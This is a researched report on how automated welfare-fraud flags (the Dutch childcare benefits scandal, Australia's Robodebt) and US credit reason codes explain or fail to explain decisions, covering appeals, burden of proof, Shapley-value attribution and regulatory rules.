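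These changes made it easier to reach someone who could help, but Glenn found that the letters and portal still did not explain averaging clearly enough. He recommended telling people that an averaged debt might be less accurate, especially if their income varied. He also wanted the department to rewrite the note that sent callers back to their online accounts, keep training its compliance specialists and make sure other staff referred people to those specialists.

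The department agreed to all eight of his recommendations, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found that it had made "significant progress" on them. The new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, told a Senate inquiry in September 2019 that most were in place, but that he had made four more and was still receiving complaints (Manthorpe 2019, *Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program*). Clearer letters could warn people that averaging might be wrong, but the department still raised debts without knowing what people had earned each fortnight. When it stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, it required compliance staff to find "additional proof", according to The Conversation's *Department of Human Services*.

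In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia explain its processes in plain language, consult frontline staff when it designs new programs, and have managers review and respond to their feedback. It also recommended that senior executives spend time serving the public. Services Australia says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. The Mandarin's *Purging robodebt infection from APS will take time, Skinner tells staff* reports that the agency's head, Rebecca Skinner, told staff that year about rules for debt recovery, which include not pursuing a debt while someone is disputing it.

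Services Australia now gives employees written steps for answering questions about old debts. Under its guidance on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, employees should first find out whether a caller wants to know if a past debt was part of the scheme, discuss repaying an outstanding debt, or ask something else about the inquiry.

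## Why objections and appeals did not bring out the missing grounds

In both countries, people who could not get an explanation from staff still had the right to ask the agency to reconsider its decision and then to appeal to a court or tribunal. In principle, an appeal should expose a decision without grounds, because the agency has to justify it to someone independent.

However, a person contesting a decision needs to know what to dispute. A parent claiming Dutch childcare benefit had to prove the hours of care, the costs and her payments. With a timesheet, an invoice and a bank statement for each month, she would have 36 documents for a year of care. She can look for the right bank statement if the agency tells her that proof of her March payment is missing, but if it tells her only that her proof is insufficient, she may send the same incomplete set again.

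### The 232 families

In July 2014 Toeslagen decided to stop the childcare benefit of about 232 families who all used the same childminding agency. The tax authority's organised-fraud team had analysed signals of possible misuse, and inspectors who visited 20 childminders had found missing or doubtful timesheets at many of them. The families did not come from the risk-classification model's selection list. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) reconstructs what happened next. It was written for the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Dutch public bodies.

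The inspections had not established whether any particular family was entitled to the money. Toeslagen ended the benefits first and asked for evidence afterwards, to prevent parents from fabricating documents. The parents received five letters.

| Date in 2014 | Message to the parents |
|---|---|
| 15 July | You will receive no more childcare benefit for 2014 |
| 21 July | Bring your documents to a tax office |
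| 21 August | Formal decision: you are entitled from January to August only |
| 20 October | You are not entitled to any benefit for 2014 |
| 21 November | Formal decision: no benefit for 2014 |

The first letter did not mention the right to object, and none of the five letters specified which documents were missing. An employee at a tax office counter noted that one couple had brought what looked like the right papers, and asked colleagues to phone if anything was missing. Toeslagen gave no parent a second chance to complete the file. A mother who asked which documents it still needed kept receiving the general list. According to a note in the files, staff were to promise nothing and say only that the agency was still assessing the information and might ask for more.

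Toeslagen argued that parents could, with difficulty, have worked out from their own records what was missing. That might be true of a parent who knew she had skipped a payment, but many parents had handed in everything on the list. The agency later agreed that it should have given better reasons.

The parents filed 390 objections. By November 2016 Toeslagen had decided 344 of them and upheld 51 percent. It had missed the legal deadline in 160 cases, by an average of eighteen months. For the 2014 benefit, even a successful objection could restore payments only up to 1 September. Parents needed a new application for the months after that, and the computer system rejected any with a start date of 1 September. Toeslagen said it would have accepted a start date of 2 September, but it had deliberately not told parents they could apply again.

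According to the parents' lawyer, officials handling the objections then asked for proof of payment for September to December. Most parents had none, because they could not pay for childcare without the benefit.

On 8 March 2017 the administrative law division of the Council of State, the highest court for benefit cases, ruled in favour of one parent. It found that Toeslagen had not made clear what was wrong and had bypassed the rules for suspending a payment, which required a concrete indication of a problem. Toeslagen promised to reconsider the objections it had rejected, but Van den Berg and colleagues report that it would not reopen the files of parents who had never objected.

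That year the government told the Tweede Kamer that the method had suited the political climate of 2013 and 2014 but had not always produced the desired result. In a later case, the court accepted that one of the families could not pay for care from September because the benefit had stopped so suddenly, Nextens reports.

### Why so few people objected

Applicants selected by the risk-classification model objected much less often. The 92,882 reviews from 2014 to 2019 led to about 3,700 objections, or 4 per 100 reviews, and 334 court appeals. People seldom contest a decision in their favour, so it is fairer to count only the roughly 62,000 reviews in which caseworkers reduced or stopped a benefit, which gives 6 objections per 100.

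Some people doubtless did not object because they accepted the correction as right, and others because they had too little at stake. In the 2024 sample by Dienst Toeslagen, parents contested 30 of 100 stopped childcare benefits, 16 of 100 benefits that caseworkers had cut by at least 45 percent, and 4 of 100 benefits with smaller cuts.

These sample figures include requests for revision as well as formal objections. Applying them to all the benefits that caseworkers stopped after the model selected them gives an estimate of about 6,400 challenges, far more than the 3,700 objections on record. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that many people asked for a revision instead of objecting. One of the 232 parents asked for a revision on the advice of a tax official. The agency took years to reply and refused her request, and she believes she should have objected.

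The parents at the childminding agency also had the advantage of knowing others in the same position, and one lawyer represented about 45 of them. The applicants the model selected had no connection with one another and did not know that a model had picked them, so they could not compare letters and notice a pattern.

Even parents who objected could challenge only the benefit decision. Placing an application on a selection list is not a formal decision under Dutch law, so parents could not object to it. Amnesty International concluded that parents could not defend themselves against the model and that this obstructed their right to an effective remedy. A parent could win back her money by finding the missing paper, but neither she nor the official who upheld her objection would learn why the model had selected her application.

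### Incomplete and blacked-out files

Dutch law requires an agency to let objectors see the documents in their case and, if they appeal, to send those documents to the court. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents in the scandal, said that in her clients' experience the tax office "broke the law by withholding documents", according to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

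When most of the parents in the 232 families objected, an important inspection report was not yet final. Inspectors had examined the childminding agency's records in May 2014 but did not finalise their report until May 2016, so for two years nobody outside the tax authority could test the evidence behind the suspicion. The agency's director received the report that December and disputed its findings.

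In late 2019 parents who had asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. Public anger over this contributed to the resignation of Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, that December. A parent cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage contains the reason for the check or something officials may have good reason to withhold, such as an informant's name.

### The Council of State's strict reading

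A complete file might not have helped many parents, because the Council of State interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid the full cost of childcare had no right to any benefit for it.

Suppose a year of care costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 90 percent. The parent receives €9,000 and should pay the remaining €1,000 herself, but she can prove payments of only €9,500.

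| Reading of the law | Benefit she may keep | Amount she must repay |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | €0 | €9,000 |
| In proportion to the costs she paid | €8,550 | €450 |

Under the strict reading, one unproven payment was enough for a judge to uphold the whole demand, so the judge did not need to ask what had prompted the check or how large the gap was. The March 2017 ruling did not change this reading, because the parent in that case had paid the full costs from January to August.

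In October 2019 the Council of State changed its position, allowing benefits in proportion to the costs a parent had paid and requiring Toeslagen to consider whether a repayment demand was disproportionate. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argued that the law had never obliged the agency to demand everything back, so the courts had not been obliged to approve full repayment demands. In November 2021 the Council published a review of its own role and acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading of the law for too long.

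Aleid Wolfsen, the chairman of the data protection authority, went further and told the broadcaster NOS that the court had taken part in discrimination, because it had apparently failed to notice that the cases largely concerned people with dual nationality. Judges who handled many of these cases might have noticed a pattern, but they could hardly have learned about the model's nationality indicator from individual files, since even the caseworkers did not know which indicators had led to a selection.

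### What the parliamentary inquiries concluded

In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), a parliamentary committee concluded that the administrative courts had for years helped to sustain a harsh application of the rules that the law did not require, and had neglected their duty to protect individuals. It also criticised the tax authority and the ministry for supplying poor information. Amnesty International, which based its account of the harm partly on this report, lists the obstruction of legal procedures and incorrect information among the features of the scandal. Ten months after the committee reported, Amnesty still described the model as an underreported part of the scandal.

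The second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Blind to People and the Law), published in February 2024, blamed parliament, the government and the courts, and examined the model more closely. According to Dienst Toeslagen, it found that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and no correction for bias, and that its use had violated the rights to equal treatment and private life. It also criticised the spread of unlawfully processed data and risk scores, and found that in practice the agency had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

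The finding about the indicators seems to contradict the ministry's written statement that it never used indicators without predictive value. Both could be true if the indicators predicted which applications would fail a strict review but were poor evidence of real mistakes. An individual appeal could not have settled this, because doing so requires the scorecards and the outcomes of many reviews.

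### Tribunal decisions that only the parties saw

In Australia, independent reviewers did find that the grounds were missing. After an internal review, a person with an averaged debt could appeal to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where hearings were informal and the department usually took no part. Either side could then appeal to a second tier, where the department appeared as the opposing party.

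Some people had trouble getting past internal review. *Social security inquiry*, a 2025 paper by the Administrative Review Council, which advises the government on administrative law, summarises evidence to the Royal Commission and parliamentary committees. People described receiving decisions without sufficient reasons and conflicting information about their rights. Staff refused some of them a formal review or steered them towards a less formal reassessment, much as the Dutch official had steered a parent towards a request for revision.

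From 2016 onwards, people who reached the tribunal had a good chance of having debts based on averaging set aside. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, tribunal members were not satisfied that averaged income proved the debt in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114, so the department lost the argument about averaging in almost four out of five cases. Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gave parliament a slightly lower figure of 424 rejections.

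One decision, dated 8 March 2017, concluded that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the Royal Commission's findings. The Dutch Council of State condemned Toeslagen's procedure on the same day.

The department did not appeal. It also did not challenge five decisions against averaging by Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal. Each ruling helped the person who brought the case, but the department kept raising debts against others in the same way. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so a recipient with an identical debt could not read and use the reasoning. An appeal to the second tier would have forced the department to defend averaging in person, and a further appeal could have led to a Federal Court judgment that the department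 could not ignore.

Elizabeth Bundy, who headed the department's appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that she had never read the decision of 8 March, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said that nobody could read all of the roughly 13,000 decisions a year. But her branch had already singled out the tribunal's decisions on the online system, and in April 2017 she sent a summary of them to the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino. An updated version in May noted that there were no grounds to appeal against the March decision. Bundy accepted at the inquiry that not appealing amounted to admitting that the decision was right.

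In early 2018 another of Carney's decisions reached Renée Leon, who had become head of the department. "Did we make an error?" she asked. Musolino replied that the department had not, because it had relied on the information it had at the time. When Leon later asked whether the scheme was lawful, Musolino told her that officials could use the best evidence available. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Royal Commission answered this argument by saying that the evidence must be able to support the decision.

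No outside body was well placed to connect the decisions. According to Crikey, the government had disbanded the Administrative Review Council, which had overseen the review system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended reinstating the council. The commission also wanted both departments to have a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions, and the tribunal's successor to publish them. The council has since returned, and the new tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law.

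### Amato and Prygodicz

The department could leave a tribunal decision unpublished and unanswered, but not a Federal Court case. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt there in early 2019, but the department cancelled the debt, which left the court with nothing to decide. Deanna Amato, the Austudy recipient who had worked for half the year, then brought a second case with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The department had demanded about A$2,750 from her and taken her tax refund.

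On 27 November 2019, eight days after the minister announced an end to debts based solely on averaging, the government conceded the case. With both sides' agreement, the court declared the demand invalid because the information the official had could not support the conclusion that she owed the money. The tribunal had reached essentially the same conclusion more than two and a half years earlier.

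Amato's case concerned one person's debt, but the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* covered hundreds of thousands of people. The claim challenged the method that had produced all the debts, so they did not each have to find the error in their own figures. The government settled in November 2020, just before the trial. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he called the scheme "a shameful chapter" in the administration of social security.

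The Australian Government later acknowledged the Royal Commission's finding that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

### Whether a right of appeal makes up for an unexplained flag

Agencies can argue that a flag needs no explanation because anyone who loses money can appeal, and the appeals offer some support for this. Toeslagen upheld about half of the 232 families' decided objections, and the Australian tribunal rejected most of the averaging it examined. The parents and the Australian recipients could win without knowing why the agency had singled them out.

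Whether they could win without knowing the grounds for the decision depended largely on who had to prove the facts.

| | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof in law | The parent had to prove her costs and payments | The department needed evidence of a debt |
| Usual result on review | Until October 2019 the highest court upheld full repayment if any of the costs remained unproven | The first tier usually rejected averaging |
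| Effect on other people | The strict reading applied to all parents | The department carried on until November 2019 |

The department's inability to explain an averaged debt counted against it once the case reached the tribunal, whereas Toeslagen's failure to explain what was missing counted against the parent. An appeal therefore protects citizens much less when they bear the burden of proof, unless the agency has to state precisely what it doubts.

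A favourable burden of proof still helps only those who appeal. If people contest 10 percent of wrong decisions and win 80 percent of those challenges, appeals correct 8 percent of the wrong decisions and leave 92 percent in place. Robodebt produced illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, roughly a thousand for each of the 431 rejections at the tribunal. Many others had their debts corrected earlier by supplying payslips, but they had to find that evidence themselves.

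Appeals could correct more than these figures suggest if an agency applied each ruling to everyone in the same position. The department could have done this in 2017, without waiting for hundreds of thousands of people to object. Toeslagen could have reviewed the cases of families who had not objected.

A flag could also harm parents without leading to a decision they could appeal. In 37 percent of the childcare reviews that followed selection by the model, about 9,600 cases, the benefit stayed the same or went up. Some of these parents had waited months for their money while a caseworker looked for a problem that nobody had specified.

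## How credit scoring produces reason codes

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused. Many use reason codes, which are short standard statements of the main factors that lowered a credit score or led to a refusal. A computer can choose the codes from the same points that produced the score, so a lender can send reasons with thousands of refusals without anyone studying each file.

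### The duty to give reasons

Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, publishes the notification rules as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender that refuses an application must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If she asks within 60 days, the lender must provide them within 30.

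A lender may not explain a refusal by saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. Everyone a scorecard refuses has failed to reach the required score, so this answer only repeats the refusal. It gives the applicant nothing to correct and does not help a regulator see whether the lender relied on something unlawful. Toeslagen's caseworkers knew about as little when they received an application marked "high risk".

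The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". If "age of automobile" was a main reason, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

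If a scorecard and an employee each assess an application, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. A lender that had enough information to decide may not give "incomplete application" as the reason.

Regulation B sets no limit on the number of reasons, but according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires anyone who turns a person down because of a credit report, including an employer or landlord, to disclose any credit score used and the "key factors" behind it. The act, in govinfo's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers*, defines these as the factors that lowered that person's score, in order of their effect. It limits the list to four, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries.

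These key factors do not replace the reasons Regulation B requires, because a lender may refuse someone over something the credit score does not include. For example, an applicant with a good score may earn too little for the loan she wants. A list of what kept her score from being higher would not mention her income, which was the reason for the refusal.

Congress required lenders to explain their decisions for two reasons, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). It expected the requirement to reduce discrimination, and it wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short so that they could improve their position or correct mistakes.

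### Calculating reasons from a scorecard

On a credit scorecard, where safer applicants usually get more points, the lender takes a reference value for each indicator and subtracts the refused applicant's points:

Shortfall = reference points − applicant's points

The lender then ranks the applicant's shortfalls from the reference value and reports the largest. The reference value can be the maximum number of points or an average for some group of applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 180 and the lender reports two reasons.

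| Indicator | Applicant's points | Maximum | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall from maximum | Shortfall from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Share of credit limit used | 30 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 75 | 30 | 55 | 10 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 20 | 40 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 265 | 182 | 145 | 62 |

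If the lender compares the applicant's points with the maximum for each factor, the reasons are the length of her credit history and the share of her credit limit she uses. If it compares them with the average for people who just passed, the reasons become the share of her limit she uses and her payment history. The length of her history is no longer a reason because people who just passed were also far from the maximum on that factor. Perhaps only someone who has borrowed for decades gets all 75 points for it.

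Under the commentary, a lender can compare the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these.

The two approved methods can also produce different main reasons, so two lenders with the same scorecard could lawfully give the same woman different explanations. Suppose that all applicants, including the very safe ones, average 66, 48, 40 and 24 points on the four indicators. Her shortfalls are then 16, 18, 20 and 4, and the main reason is again the length of her credit history.

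Neither list shows what would get her the loan. If she improved her payment history and use of credit to match the averages of people who barely passed, she would score 170 and still be refused.

### Shapley values for models that are not sums

A model built from boosted trees, like Rotterdam's, does not assign each input a fixed number of points that lenders could subtract. They can instead use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

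The calculation starts with the record of a reference applicant, usually someone who passed, and replaces that person's values with the refused applicant's one at a time. As in the comparison of Anna and Bert, the size of each change can depend on the order. The Shapley value of an indicator is its average effect over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

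Here φⱼ is the Shapley value of indicator j, and n is the number of indicators. The sum runs over every set S of the other indicators, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of indicators in S. The term v(S) is the model's score for a record with the applicant's values for the indicators in S and the reference person's values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the indicators in which exactly those in S come before j.

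With two indicators, there are only two orders, and each counts for half. Suppose a model gives higher scores to riskier applicants.

| Record | Score |
|---|---|
| Reference person: long credit history, low card use | 10 |
| Short history, low card use | 12 |
| Long history, high card use | 14 |
| Refused applicant: short history, high card use | 26 |

High card use adds 4 if it is the first change (from 10 to 14) and 14 if it is the second (from 12 to 26), so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 9. The short history adds 2 or 12, which gives 7. The two values add up to the full gap of 16 between the two people, and card use is listed as the first reason because its value is larger. On a scorecard, the order would make no difference, and each Shapley value would equal the shortfall from the reference person's points.

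The number of records to score doubles with every added indicator. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, sorted the contents of a credit file into six groups, so each comparison with a reference person took 64 runs of the model. With hundreds of separate indicators, software has to use shortcuts instead of scoring every combination.

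Some of the combined records also describe people who could not exist. A record might pair one person's card balance and credit limit with another person's percentage of the limit used, although the first two figures determine the third. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore always replaced these three indicators together.

### Indicators that overlap or work together

Overlapping indicators, like Rotterdam's language variables, can move an applicant's biggest problem down the list of reasons. Total card balance, for example, measures nearly the same thing as "share of credit limit used". If the lender in the scorecard example scored both, the applicant might fall 15 points short of the average on each. Payment history, with a shortfall of 20, would then be the first reason, even though her card debt still accounts for a shortfall of 30.

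Shapley values can split a problem in the same way. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two indicators that record the same missed payments. Whichever is considered first supplies all their information about default risk, and the other adds nothing, so averaging the two orders gives each indicator half of the combined effect.

A lender can avoid this by calculating one value for the whole group, which is generally not the sum of the separate values. But a single value for a group such as card borrowing does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit. The law requires the lender to give a specific reason, so it still has to decide which to name.

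Indicators that raise risk only in combination cause a different problem. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments and credit enquiries each raise it independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this factor is put right |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
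| Credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries, even though fixing either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had recorded her card use wrongly, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

Ranking factors by the right-hand column does not always work either. Suppose a model adds a penalty if at least one of two things is wrong, and both are. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so this method would attribute none of the penalty to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender needs to justify how it divides joint effects, and that the regulation does not settle the question.

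### Whom to compare the applicant with

The choice of reference person matters as much for Shapley values as the reference points do for a scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov tested this on invented credit files, for which they knew the true risk of default. They trained a boosted-tree model, refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants and calculated the reasons for 400 refusals in each of five simulations. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen first at random and then for their similarity to the applicant in the model's trees.

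Changing the comparison group changed the main reason for 32 percent of the refused applicants, although the model and their files stayed the same. When the researchers instead kept the comparison group the same and replaced the model's estimates with the true risk, the main reason changed for only about 7 percent. The researchers had built interactions into the simulated population, so the share could be lower or higher at a real lender.

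One applicant had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53 percent of a credit limit of about $31,000. The figures below are in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds of default.

| Group of indicators | Compared with a random selection | Compared with similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Cards and other revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
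| Length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| Total gap (rounded) | 1.76 | 1.75 |

On average, the randomly selected people used as much of their credit limits as the applicant did, but only 54 percent had missed payments, so the applicant's missed payments stood out. The similar people had all missed payments too, but they used only 27 percent of their limits, so the applicant's card debt stood out instead. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. Both explanations correctly account for the gap, and the calculation cannot determine which group the lender should use.

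In this case, a correct reason could also mislead. Compared with the random selection, the second reason would be the length of the applicant's credit history, which was more than 24 years. In this simulation, a short history lowered the risk for people who used much of their credit, so the applicant's long history counted against them. Regulation B does not require a lender to say whether the history was too long or too short, so the lender could write "length of credit history", and almost anyone would take that to mean "too short". A real model may contain no such pattern, but boosted trees can learn one if it is in the data.

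Other common comparisons are less closely tied to the decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts need from explanations under European data protection law, includes a refused credit application explained with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. The explanation starts from the average score for "good credit", 0.7, and breaks down the fall to the applicant's 0.32. It therefore explains the gap between the applicant's score and an average that may be well above the score needed for approval.

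Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that allows several reference profiles, but they illustrated it with a profile that was favourable on every indicator. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the cut-off, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. Using such a profile would rule out some poor comparisons, but it would not have settled the case above, where everyone in both groups had only just passed.

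### How accurate and useful the reasons are

The best recent evidence from lenders comes from CFPB examinations of car loan companies. In its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), the agency reported that some of these companies' models used more than a thousand variables, and that the lenders had not checked whether their methods for selecting reasons were accurate. Examiners told them to test those methods. The lenders changed their policies and submitted test reports, which the agency was still reviewing in January 2025.

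The examiners found that the lenders could not show that the reasons were right. They did not report how many notices were wrong or how many lenders were involved. The finding still matters for any agency considering copying the practice, because these lenders had a legal duty to be accurate and a regulator that checked.

Testing a list of reasons is difficult because sensible tests can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues compare several tests, including two that suit such a list. One keeps only the named factors and checks whether they are enough to produce the result. The other removes them and checks whether the result changes.

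Suppose an applicant has two serious problems, either of which would have led the lender to refuse her, and the notice names only one. The notice passes the first test because the lender would have refused her for that problem alone. It fails the second because the lender would still have refused her without that problem. A lender that reports only the test its notices pass could make them look more accurate than they are.

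There is less evidence on whether the reasons help applicants. The car loan examinations concerned the lenders' methods, and neither Shanklin and colleagues nor Sudjianto and Burakov tested notices on people who had been refused. Their examples show that a notice can meet a strict standard of accuracy and still direct an applicant to the wrong part of her credit file. A reason is most likely to help when it points to a single entry she can check, such as a payment recorded as missed that she remembers making on time.

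### What remains of the rules on complex models

The CFPB had explained its reading of existing law on complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons even if it does not fully understand its model, and that it cannot use the model's opacity as an excuse for failing to do so.

According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could not choose the closest reason from the checklist on the agency's sample forms if it was not the real one. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, citing "insufficient projected income" would probably not comply, even if the lender believed that profession predicted income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to disclose details such as the type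 of shop, not just "purchasing history".

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that people should not rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that even lawful guidance should be reinstated only if it was needed to reduce the compliance burden.

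The duty remains because the circulars had not created it. The regulation still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires them to describe the factors actually scored. The withdrawal removed the agency's detailed reading, including the example of the profession and the explicit statement that lenders must be able to validate the methods they use to explain a complex model. A court could still reach the same conclusions from the regulation. Guidance from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can continue to use the withdrawn interpretations in lawsuits.

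Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has no longer included the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Shanklin and colleagues note that the notice requirements and the ban on intentional discrimination remain. A notice may therefore accurately name an indicator that mostly harms one ethnic group, but that effect alone no longer breaks the regulation. Two civil society organisations sued over the changes in October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

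The advocacy group Better Markets complained in November 2026 that AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ignored the risk of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go further than the federal rules by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The applicant with the wrongly recorded card use could then find the mistake even though it was not among the reasons she was given.

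## Whether reason codes would work for welfare fraud flags

Toeslagen could have explained its selections much as American lenders explain refusals. With little effort, an analyst could have compared each selected application's points with a reference value and listed the largest shortfalls beside the citizen service number in the output file. It is less certain that this would have made the reviews fairer, because a caseworker who knows why an application was selected may either check the right thing or start to believe that something is wrong.

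### The codes for one childcare application

Suppose a single mother of two came to the Netherlands eighteen months ago and has just found a full-time job. She applies for 180 hours of childcare a month at a centre 11 kilometres from her home. The points below are invented. As on a credit scorecard, more points mean less risk.

| Possible code | Shortfall from the average application | Shortfall from applications that just missed the list | What the caseworker could check |
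|---|---|---|---|
| Recent citizen service number | 24 | 3 | Nothing, since the benefit does not depend on it |
| Small own contribution | 20 | 4 | Very little, since it follows from her low income |
| Many hours of childcare | 18 | 12 | Whether she works enough hours to justify them |
| Long distance to the childcare centre | 9 | 8 | Whether her registered address is up to date |

If the agency reports two codes and compares her application with those that just missed the list, the codes are the hours and the distance, and the caseworker can ask a short, specific question about each. If it compares her application with the average one, the codes are her service number and her small contribution, which give the caseworker almost nothing to ask about.

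The comparison with the average would still have helped anyone looking for discrimination. The parents the real model selected often had recent service numbers, so the people just below the cut-off probably had them too. Comparing the selected parents with those people would have made the most troubling indicator look unimportant. An agency would therefore do well to calculate both lists, one for the caseworker and one for the people who supervise the model.

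Toeslagen would also have had to recalculate the near misses every month, because the cut-off changed with the number of available staff. The mother's reason codes could change between two runs even if her application stayed the same.

A caseworker also needs to know whether a factor raised or lowered the score, which lenders don't have to say. A reason such as "Distance to the childcare centre: 11 km, above the threshold of 10 km" would at least make it possible to notice if the agency had the wrong address for the centre.

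### Rotterdam, SyRI and Robodebt

Reason codes for Rotterdam's model would have been approximations, and producing them would have required the same choices about comparison groups and overlapping variables that lenders face with boosted trees. Some codes would have been accurate but useless, such as "comment present", which would have meant only that a caseworker had written a note, because the model did not receive the note's content.

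Readable codes might still have embarrassed the city into removing some variables. El Aazani and colleagues judged which of the variables a municipality could acceptably use to select people. They accepted age, missed appointments and living arrangements, but rejected gender, neighbourhood, number of children, visits to a psychologist and officials' opinions of how assertive or professional someone seemed. A consultant who read "visits a psychologist" as the reason for a re-examination could have objected without statistical training. Rotterdam has not used the model since the beginning of 2022, and tried but failed to develop a better one, according to the Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that Dutch authorities use.

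Any reason code also depends on the model producing the same result from the same input. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the municipality of Nissewaard stopped using a fraud algorithm from the supplier Totta Data Lab after the research organisation TNO found that it did not do this. A reason calculated from one run of such a program might not explain the result of the next.

SyRI would have been easier to explain. If one agency treated someone as single and another treated them as married, the report about them could have carried the code "household status differs between welfare and healthcare benefit". The officials who received the report presumably saw that contradiction in the data anyway. The person could have received the code only if the government had lifted the duty of confidentiality.

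A reason code would have been the wrong remedy for Robodebt. "Income differs from tax record" was true of the student who worked from July to December, but she could not have used it to find the error. She needed to see the calculation, "A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000, counted in every fortnight from January to June". Anyone who remembers leaving a job in December can see that this counts income from months when they had already left.

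### How a flag differs from a credit refusal

When a lender refuses a loan, its reasons explain a decision it has already made. A fraud flag only starts an inquiry, and a caseworker who sees a reason code with the file might use it as a reason for the decision. "Long distance to the childcare centre" can explain why the agency looked at an application, but it cannot justify stopping the benefit. The agency would have to leave the code out of the decision letter unless its check found a fact that affected entitlement, such as an unreported move.

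Lenders may also act on a correlation. If people with many recent credit enquiries default more often, a lender can refuse an applicant for that reason without showing that she would have defaulted. A benefits agency, however, has to establish the facts about the individual parent. Suspicion of fraud was rare even among the applications the model ranked highest. In a sample of 1,200 files that the model had selected, Dienst Toeslagen found fewer than ten that caseworkers had passed to a fraud team or another supervision team.

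A credit notice is also supposed to help the applicant do better next time. That makes sense for missed payments, but nobody would want a mother to find a partner, work fewer hours or move closer to the childcare centre to lower her risk score. A reason code is useful to her if it lets her correct a wrong entry or send the document that settles the doubt.

The caseworker and the applicant therefore need different wording. A caseworker can start from "Check working hours against hours of care." The mother needs to know that the agency is asking about her hours because she has requested a lot of care, that it is not accusing her, and that she can answer the question with her new employment contract.

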